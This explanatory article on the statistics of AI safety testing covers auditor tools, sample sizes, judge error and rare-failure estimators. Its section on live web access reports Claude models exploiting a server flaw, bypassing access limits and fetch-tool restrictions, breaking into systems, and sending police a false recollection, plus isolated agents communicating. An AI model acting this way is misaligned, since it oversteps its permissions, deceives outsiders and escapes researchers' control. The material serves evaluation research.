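Some tools have a language model invent the test situations. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes its three parts, an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor is a model that starts from a seed instruction, a paragraph about what to look for, such as flattery towards a user in a manic episode. It invents the user, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. It can also invent tools and their results. If the target resists,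 the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions.

Rollback makes Petri better at finding failures but worse at measuring how often they happen. If a target fails on 10% of attempts and rollback gives the auditor five independent attempts, the target will fail at least once about 41% of the time. Researchers who want a rate per conversation can switch rollback off. For measuring a single behaviour, Meridian Labs recommends Bloom, which Anthropic has integrated with Petri.

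Bloom starts from a configuration file, called a seed, in which the researcher describes a behaviour and can include example transcripts. It then works in four stages. A model first works out what the behaviour involves, then writes scenarios meant to bring it out. Next, a model plays the user and the tools in each scenario. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main result is the proportion of transcripts that score at least 7. The same seed produces different scenarios and conversations on each run, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the seed with every result. In their comparison of 16 models, they generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour and reported how much the results varied.

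Whether a test detects a behavior can depend on which model is the auditor. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to grow more and more peppy as a conversation went on, and compared it with the same model without that instruction. They tried four models as the auditor in Bloom's third stage. With GPT-5, the two versions differed by about one point on the ten-point scale. With the other auditors, they differed by about six. Anyone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the peppy model was normal. The model that writes the scenarios matters too. When models wrote questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

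A plan can fix the seed instructions, the versions of the auditor and judge, the turn limit, the use of rollback, and the number of conversations. It should also fix the total budget, including any trial searches, because a longer search finds more. The version of Petri also matters, because a score from 2025 isn't comparable with one from today. Anthropic first tested models with 111 seed instructions, and Petri now comes with more than 170. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic revised the seed instructions and added a classifier that checks whether the auditor is behaving realistically. In the current version, this check is off by default.

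A plan cannot specify the situations before the auditor has written them. With Bloom, researchers can generate the scenarios once and then start from the third stage for each model, as DZone describes. They can read and register the scenarios in between, and every model then starts from the same ones. Petri's auditor improvises in response to the target, so two targets may end up in quite different situations. Comparing them is still useful, but it shows which model failed more often under this auditor's search, and researchers should state this in the estimand.

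Bloom's stopping rule also belongs in the plan. Bloom ends a conversation when the auditor has elicited the behaviour or the turns run out, so the transcript misses any retraction the model would have made in its next message.

### When a test reaches real websites

Because Bloom simulates tool results, it can't show how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can make an evaluation more realistic by giving the agent access to the live web, but then they no longer control the environment.

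Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what happened when Claude had such access. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports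 that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Even when an agent does no harm, live websites are hard to use in a planned study because their owners can change them between runs and researchers can't reset them after an agent submits a form. Claude's use of URL shorteners to get around the researchers' limit on the fetching tool also shows that a list of tools isn't a complete list of what an agent can do.

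Researchers sometimes wrongly believe that their test environment is closed. In the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A preregistered plan for those tests would have wrongly described the environment as closed.

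A plan can at least require someone to test the network before the first run and monitor it afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders but cuts runs short, and if researchers exclude those runs, they may remove the worst behaviour in the study. The plan should therefore count an escape attempt as a failure but treat an accidental connection separately, since that is the researchers' mistake.

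### One scenario set or a range of variants

Researchers can use one fixed set of scenarios to give each new model the same test and see whether results improve. But the results may depend on details that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and developers can train their models on scenarios they have seen. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can instead register a range of models, prompts and settings, provided they run and report the whole range.

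It makes sense to fix what the company will control in deployment and vary what it won't. The system prompt and scaffold can usually stay the same, and Petri now has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with the real ones. Users, however, will differ. If researchers use two models as synthetic users and make each one patient or angry, brief or talkative, and right or wrong about the facts, they get 16 combinations. Running 120 scenarios once per combination takes 1,920 runs. If this is too expensive, they can use a fractional factorial design, which Morris and colleagues consider the most satisfactory substitute for a full one. A well-chosen half of the combinations would take 960 runs and still show the effect of each factor, as long as interactions among three or more factors are small.

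The plan also needs a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro lists three options: showing the result of every combination (a specification curve), pooling them in a statistical model, or reporting the worst case. The choice can change the decision. In the deception audit, changing the synthetic user moved compliance from 82% to above 90%. If the pass threshold were 85%, the system would pass on the average of the two results but fail on the worst case.

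## Performance measures and the number of runs

Whether researchers report the average or the worst case, the failure rate they publish is an estimate from a finite number of runs, so a second evaluation under the same plan would give a slightly different rate. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the Monte Carlo standard error, but they often neglect it in their own simulation studies. Siepe and colleagues found that 77% of the psychology studies they reviewed reported no uncertainty for their performance measures, and only 8% gave a reason for the number of runs. The median number of runs was 900 per condition.

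### Four measures and their standard errors

In a statistical simulation, a method usually produces one estimate per run, often with a confidence interval or a test result. *Bias* is the average estimate minus the true value. The *empirical standard error* is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs. *Coverage* is the proportion of runs in which the confidence interval contains the true value, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. The *rejection rate* is the proportion of runs in which a test rejects its null hypothesis. This is the false alarm rate if the null hypothesis is true and the test's power if it is false.

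In the formulas below, which Siepe and colleagues also give, n is the number of runs, S is the standard deviation of the estimates, C is the coverage, R is the rejection rate and SE is the target Monte Carlo standard error.

| Measure | Monte Carlo standard error | Runs needed | Use in a test of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | S/√n | S²/SE² | None, because nobody knows the true rate |
| Empirical standard error | S/√(2(n − 1)) | 1 + S²/(2SE²) | Only if researchers repeat the whole evaluation |
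| Coverage | √(C(1 − C)/n) | C(1 − C)/SE² | None, because nobody knows the true rate |
| Rejection rate | √(R(1 − R)/n) | R(1 − R)/SE² | The same formulas apply to the failure rate |

The survival simulation described earlier had 1,600 runs because its designers wanted to estimate the bias with a standard error of 0.005 and expected the estimates to have a standard deviation of at most 0.2 (0.2²/0.005² = 1,600). The model with the false assumption had a bias of 0.049, with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.003. The bias is more than ten times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

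All four measures apply when researchers test an evaluation method against a known answer. Suppose they have run a model on a huge pool of scenarios and know that it fails 5% of the time. They want to check a smaller procedure that picks 50 of the scenarios at random, runs each one 40 times, and reports a failure rate with a 95% confidence interval. They repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The average reported rate minus 5% is the bias, the standard deviation of the 1,000 rates is the empirical standard error, and the share of intervals that contain 5% is the coverage. If the procedure also tests whether the failure rate is below some limit, the share of repetitions in which the test finds that it is below the limit is a rejection rate.

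Even when researchers don't know the true failure rate, they can estimate the empirical standard error by repeating the evaluation, as Gupta and colleagues did with three sets of 100 conversations. Researchers do most evaluations only once, and then the performance measure is the proportion of runs that failed.

### How many runs to plan

If the true failure rate is p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives the number of runs for a chosen precision:

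n = p(1 − p)/SE²

Estimating a failure rate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 0.05 × 0.95/0.005², or 1,900 runs. The 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, 7,600.

The formula requires a value for p, which the researchers are trying to estimate. Siepe and colleagues suggest assuming a plausible value, estimating it in a small pilot study, or using the worst case of 50%, which here requires 10,000 runs. They advise making the standard error small compared with the smallest difference that matters. If the limit is 5% and a developer expects a rate of 3%, 100 runs give a standard error of 1.7 points, so the expected result is barely more than one standard error below the limit. With about 1,160 runs, it is four standard errors below.

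Comparing two systems takes more runs because both rates are uncertain. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can calculate the number needed from the size of the difference and the desired power. By the usual normal approximation, detecting the difference between 3% and 5% with 80% power takes about 1,500 runs of each system.

Many safety studies use far fewer runs. In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%. For the ten models with no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too low. A model with a true rate of 14% would have no failures in 20 runs about 5% of the time. For much rarer failures, direct sampling requires too many runs, and researchers need other estimators.

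### Repeated runs of the same scenarios

The calculation of 1,900 runs assumes that each run is an independent draw from the population of scenarios. In practice, researchers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each many times, which gives them less information than the same number of independent draws. If a model always fails in some scenarios and never fails in the others, running the same scenario a second time adds no information.

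The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if every scenario has the same failure rate and 1 if repeated runs of a scenario always end the same way. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the overall failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, uses this formula to calculate the effective sample size of its repeated tasks. With 50 scenarios, 40 runs of each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. The 2,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 157 independent runs. For a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all 2,000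 runs were independent.

A correlation of 0.3 is not unusually high. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each benchmark question. They found correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and between about 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. They treat a high correlation as good news because it means that the agent behaves consistently, but it also makes repeats less useful. The correlation may be higher or lower for harmful behaviour than for the correct answers measured here, so researchers should estimate it in pilot runs.

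More repeats can't make up for too few scenarios. However often researchers repeat a scenario, its runs give no more information than 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.3, 50 scenarios can't give more information than 167 independent runs. To reduce the standard error to 0.5 points, researchers could run 1,900 scenarios once each or 836 scenarios five times each (4,180 runs). Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that spreading 400 runs over 100 questions instead of ten reduces the standard error by 68%. Their example assumes a higher correlation than any they measured, but at 0.3 the reduction would still be 61%.

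The right standard error also depends on the estimand. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions actually in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. Here is what it does to the example of 2,000 runs with a 5% failure rate:

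| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Failure rate on these 50 scenarios | 0.41 points |
| All 2,000 runs treated as independent | 0.49 points |
| Failure rate on the population of similar scenarios | 1.7 points |

The middle calculation is wrong for both estimands. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend it in one part of their paper, but the variance formula they give later allows for differences between questions. In the check of the 50-scenario procedure described above, confidence intervals based on the middle calculation would contain the true value of 5% only about 42% of the time.

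A simple way to get the last figure is to calculate one failure rate per scenario, take the standard deviation of the 50 rates and divide it by √50. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this kind of calculation is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. On three benchmarks and 22 language models, these gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. Those assumptions may be hard to check in a safety test where nearly all the failures come from two or three scenarios.

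*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended clustered standard errors, which account for related questions and repeated runs, and evalci calculates them. Researchers still have to state in their plan which population they want to describe. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether a developer announces an improvement could depend on a choice that many evaluations leave out.

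When two systems face the same scenarios, researchers can subtract one system's failure rate from the other's in each scenario and analyse the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some scenarios being hard for both systems. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* gives a formula for the smallest average difference that this design can detect with 80% power. With 50 scenarios and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among the differences, the smallest detectable difference is about 8 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this before the main study by using the standard deviation from pilot runs.

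Scaffolds create a similar problem. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliable each benchmark's rankings were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was at least 0.935 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, and even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1. Researchers making a claim about a model in general should therefore use part of their budget to test more scaffolds.

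### When the judge model makes mistakes

Suppose a system fails in 1% of runs, and a judge model detects 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the harmless transcripts (its specificity). In 10,000 runs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless runs. The measured failure rate is therefore 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this bias.

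*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general relationship:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88, or 1%.

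To use the correction, researchers must measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, a sample of transcripts that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the calibration set between the two kinds of transcript that makes the interval as short as possible. A plan should specify the judge, its instructions, the size of the calibration set and who labels it.

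Correcting the rate of a rare failure requires a very precise estimate of the specificity. If the researchers in the example assumed 99% instead of 98%, their corrected rate would be 2.1%, and if they assumed 97%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Measuring a specificity of 98% with a standard error of half a point takes 784 harmless transcripts with human labels. Even then, the uncertainty in the specificity alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of almost 0.6 points.

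It may take less work to have people read every transcript the judge flags. In the example, they would read 288 transcripts, reject 198 and confirm 90. The researchers would then need only the judge's sensitivity to estimate how many failures it missed. But measuring sensitivity requires enough real failures, not just planted ones.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, meaning that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The correction divides by this quantity. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, it divides by 0.2, so any error in the reported rate becomes five times as large. At minimum, the judge must flag real failures more often than harmless transcripts (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

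Researchers who use one calibration set for several AI systems assume that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Suppose systems A and B both fail 10% of the time, but the judge detects 90% of A's failures and only 70% of B's, which are more politely worded. With a specificity of 98%, the judge's failure rates are 10.8% for A and 8.8% for B. Correcting both rates with A's sensitivity gives 10% and 7.7%, so B still looks safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's rate in the full set of transcripts differs from its rate in that sample. If people label transcripts from each system, PPI++ avoids the assumption that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, but the extra labelling costs more.

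Asking the same judge to rate an item several times adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated ratings. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an item once will usually misjudge it again.

### Checking that runs are independent

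The basic standard error formulas assume that runs don't influence each other. The design effect corrects for runs that share a scenario, but not for contact between agents in different scenarios. A properly used random number generator keeps the runs of a statistical simulation separate, but researchers testing AI agents have to check that their runs are separate. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had communicated with one another.

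When agents have contact with each other, the failure rate no longer describes an agent working alone, because one agent may have learned its behaviour from another. A standard error that treats the runs as independent is also too small. If 1,200 runs form one connected group with a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 13, and the runs are worth about 92 independent ones. Researchers can't estimate that correlation from a single group, so the cautious choice is to count the whole group as one run.

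A plan can include checks for dependence between runs. Researchers can put a unique phrase in each agent's environment and search the other agents' transcripts for it, or run some agents alone and compare their failure rate with that of agents running in parallel. They can also look for failures that cluster in time. This would also reveal more ordinary kinds of dependence, such as a database that doesn't reset between runs or an overloaded server.

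Official guidance is only starting to cover such questions. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for public comment until March 31, 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent evaluations. According to the document, many of its practices also apply to them, but agent reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent runs) raise further issues. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for these.

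### Runs without a usable score

Some runs crash, time out or end with a judgement that the scoring program can't read. Statisticians have a similar problem with non-convergence, when an algorithm fails to settle on an answer. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies and found that only 23% mentioned missing results and only 14% reported how they had handled them.

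Careless handling of runs that fail to converge can mislead a field. According to Pawel and colleagues, the rule of one variable per ten events in logistic regression came from a study whose findings depended on how it treated such runs, and later researchers couldn't replicate the rule.

They distinguish three places where a result can go missing, and each has a counterpart in AI tests.

| Stage | Statistical simulation | AI test |
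|---|---|---|
| Data generation | The generator produces an invalid dataset | The database doesn't load, or the synthetic user refuses to play its part |
| Method | The algorithm doesn't converge or runs out of memory | The agent crashes or times out |
| Performance measure | The measure is undefined for a valid output | The judge model refuses to score the transcript or gives an unreadable answer |

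When the tested system refuses, the run still has an outcome, often the safe one. A program that discards every transcript containing a refusal would therefore remove many of the system's successes.

The rule for excluding runs can reverse a conclusion. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of seven meta-analysis methods, most of which try to correct for publication bias. In one condition, two of the methods failed to converge in 77% of runs. If the researchers dropped only the missing results, standard random-effects meta-analysis, which always converged, had a false alarm rate of about 2%. If they dropped every run in which any method failed, they lost 79% of the runs and the rate rose to about 7%. The target was 5%, so the method looked too cautious under the first rule and too lax under the second. The rate changed because the two methods that often failed need statistically significant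 results, so the second rule removed all the runs without any.

In an AI test, counting missing runs as failures can change the failure rate far more than excluding them. Suppose a system completes 900 of 1,000 runs and fails in 30 of those 900. The failure rate is 3.0% if researchers count the missing runs as safe, 3.3% if they exclude them, and 13% if they count them as failures. If the limit is 5%, the system passes under the first two rules but not the third. Excluding the missing runs is reasonable only if they would have failed about as often as the others.

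Automatic retries can hide the problem. Many testing programs restart a run that times out and keep only the completed attempt. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs and, because misbehaving takes longer, half of those runs time out, compared with 5% of the rest. If the program retries until every run is complete, the measured rate of misbehavior will be about 5.5%, and the report will show no missing runs. A plan should require the program to record every attempt.

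Mustahsan and colleagues counted time-outs and unrecoverable errors as incorrect answers because a user would also have got no answer. This rule is cautious for measuring an agent's capability, but in a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, it would make the model look safer, since the model might have succeeded with more time. Pawel and colleagues point out that a run that times out would often have produced a result with more computing resources, and they describe rerunning such cases with a higher limit. An AI agent may take a different course when rerun, so continuing the interrupted run is better if the software allows it.

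Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting missing results for each method and condition, even if there were none, and repeating the analysis under other reasonable rules for handling them. They also warn that replacing a performance measure because the planned one couldn't be calculated can lead to selective reporting. For a release decision, developers could report the failure rate twice, once with all missing runs counted as safe and once with all counted as failures. If the acceptable limit lies between the two figures, they need to find out why the runs went missing before they can say whether the system passed.

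## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Sometimes every run produces a usable score and none of them is a failure. The true failure rate could still be too high. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A developer who wants to show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, and more if the runs share scenarios.

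Estimating the failure rate takes even more runs. With n runs and a true failure rate of p, the relative standard error of the observed rate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected failures, which means ten million runs if the rate is 1 in 100,000 and 100 billion runs if it is 1 in a billion.

Physicists and engineers had this problem long before language models existed. They usually make the rare event more common in a controlled way, then correct their estimate for the change.

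### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers draw answers from a modified model that fails often, called the proposal. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the proposal:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original model and the proposal. Both probabilities are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities.

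Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal gives one half the time. If the proposal makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 500 answers from the proposal will contain about 250 harmful ones, so the estimate is about 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

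Angell, Singhal and colleagues used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made their proposals by activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, in this case to weaken the pattern associated with refusing. They tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates generally agreed with the rates in 10,000 answers from the original model. They also tested the method on flattery and invented facts in two of the models, and report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall.

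Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the original model can, so its estimates average out to the true rate over many samples. But researchers usually have only one sample, and its estimate may be far off. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss the second kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and researchers won't be able to tell from the sample. About once in 200 samples, an answer of the second kind will turn up with a weight of 5, and the estimate will be about 100 times too high.

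Long answers make this harder, because an answer's importance weight is a product over all its tokens. If the proposal makes each token just 1% more likely, a 50-token answer becomes about 1.6 times as likely, and a 1,000-token answer about 21,000 times as likely. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

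### Training the proposal

Steering needs examples of the failure, which are hard to get if it is very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues avoid needing these examples. They train a copy of the model to fail more often, using a signal that tends to rise as the failure gets closer, such as the probability of a word that the failure requires. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original so that the importance weights don't vary too much. They use the trained copy as the proposal.

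The tests covered 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in the output. For ten such events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in ten-token outputs from GPT-2, the method typically needed 349 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts. Direct sampling needed 87 million. The saving is smaller when training is included, but it still averaged more than 800-fold for events this rare.

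Training wastes compute when the event is common. One event was GPT-2 using "the", "was" and "and" in the same ten tokens, which happens about once in 150 tries. For that event, the new method used about 146 times as much compute as direct sampling, including the training.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare texts without training a proposal. They cut a finished text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours unusual texts. They then reweight the collected texts. They used this method to study how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none of those with a probability below about 1 in 100,000, despite having more computing time than their own method.

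### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a failure requires passing through K levels of increasing severity, its probability is a product:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level K | level K − 1)

Five levels, each with a conditional probability of 10%, give a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The algorithm works as follows:

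1. Draw a population of cases and give each a score for how close it is to failure.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen share of the population reaches it, and record that share.
3. Discard the cases below the level and copy the others until the population is back to its original size.
4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a case back below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is the failure itself, and multiply the recorded shares.

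In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations, because it is easier to make small random changes to numbers than to text. They estimate the probability that a random input makes a tiny model with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token. They use a population of 2,000 cases, and about 40% reach each new level, so estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes about 23 levels.

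The method assumes that the activations follow a particular statistical distribution, and the choice of distribution strongly affects its accuracy. When the researchers tested 12 tokens on one type of input, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with their usual distribution, which allows more extreme values. Splitting can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu report computing time rather than samples saved, and their method took more than 300 times as long as the strongest competing method.

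*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adapts the same idea to models whose internals researchers cannot see.

### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and spends more samples on answers that seem to be going wrong. Suppose 100 answers are partly written, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look worrying. The algorithm puts the 98 harmless answers in one group and the two worrying ones in another, then resamples each group to 50 answers. Each group keeps its total weight, so the 50 worrying copies share a weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. The model continues all 100 answers, and the algorithm regroups them at regular intervals. If five of the worrying copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimated failure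 rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

The estimate is unbiased however the researchers form the groups, but bad grouping makes it very imprecise. Liu and colleagues tested several grouping methods by estimating the probability that a small model would turn the opening of a children's story into something toxic. The best method grouped early drafts by the model's activations and later ones by a toxicity score, and needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout required 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, and random grouping required more than five times as many.

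Weighted ensembles also have an advantage over importance sampling if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, they could reuse the old samples, and their activation-based estimates stayed within about 3% of the reference. Importance sampling had concentrated on the original failures, and at the lowest threshold its estimate was 58% off.

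### From one prompt to many

Most of these methods estimate the failure rate for a single prompt, but small changes in wording can change that rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times. Phi-4's estimated probability of helping someone spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. If a system receives 10,000 different prompts and has a 10% failure rate on one and a one-in-a-million rate on each of the others, that one prompt accounts for about 90% of expected failures, and a test of a few hundred prompts would probably miss it.

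In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts they tested. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the upper tails of many distributions have a simple shape, which researchers can fit to the largest observed risks and extend. For example, if one prompt in 10 has a failure rate above 0.01% and one in 100 has a rate above 0.1%, a straight-line extrapolation on logarithmic scales suggests that one in 1,000 has a rate above 1%.

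From this they can calculate the chance that at least one of n future prompts has a failure rate above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of prompts at or below the threshold:

P(at least one above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will be above it is 63%. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This greatly reduces the sampling needed, but the tested prompts cannot show that the tail keeps its shape beyond the range they cover, or that real users will write similar prompts.

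The forecasts also need a failure rate for each tested prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that estimating this rate by sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the rate with importance sampling, and used 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. This was an easier test than forecasting for new topics, because a random split puts rewrites of nearly every request in both groups.

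### The estimators as simulation studies

Studies that test these estimators are simulation studies in the full ADEMP sense because they compare each estimate with a known answer, though the quality of that answer varies a lot.

| Study | Source of the known answer | Its relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10,000 answers per request | About 100% at 1 in 10,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | 4.3 billion random inputs | 48% at one in a billion |
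| Liu and colleagues, toxic stories | About one million stories | 28% at 1.24 in 100,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, single tokens | The model's own token probabilities, averaged over many outputs | About 1% for the rarest events |

The studies define their estimands clearly, but the estimands differ. Parulekar and Liu measure how often random inputs lead to a given token when the model always picks the most likely token. The other three studies fix the prompt and measure how often randomly sampling the model's output produces a failure. The efficiency gains they report therefore can't be ranked. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* defines the target probability separately from the algorithm that estimates it, so researchers can replace the algorithm without changing the estimand.

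The performance measures are the weakest part. Liu and colleagues report that their best versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference for one story opening. But the reference rests on only about 13 toxic stories, and the reported estimates are averages over 40 repetitions, each with a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated. An error of 1% is therefore mostly luck and doesn't show that a version is better than one with an error of 10%.

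Angell and colleagues left requests out of their comparison if the 10,000 reference answers contained no harmful one. This excluded about 82% of the requests for one model, Olmo-3-7B. If the estimator mistakenly gave some excluded requests a high risk, the comparison would not show it. The exclusion can also make a good estimator look bad. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer among the 10,000. If it does, the reference rate is at least ten times too high, and a perfect estimate will seem far too low.

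The same judge model scored the answers used for both the reference rates and the estimates, so its false alarms would raise both. Agreement between the two shows that the estimator works, but not that the failures are real.

None of the four studies uses coverage as its main measure. Coverage may be the most useful measure for a release decision, because a developer needs to know how often the upper limit of an interval lies above the true failure rate.

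### How the loss can change the ranking

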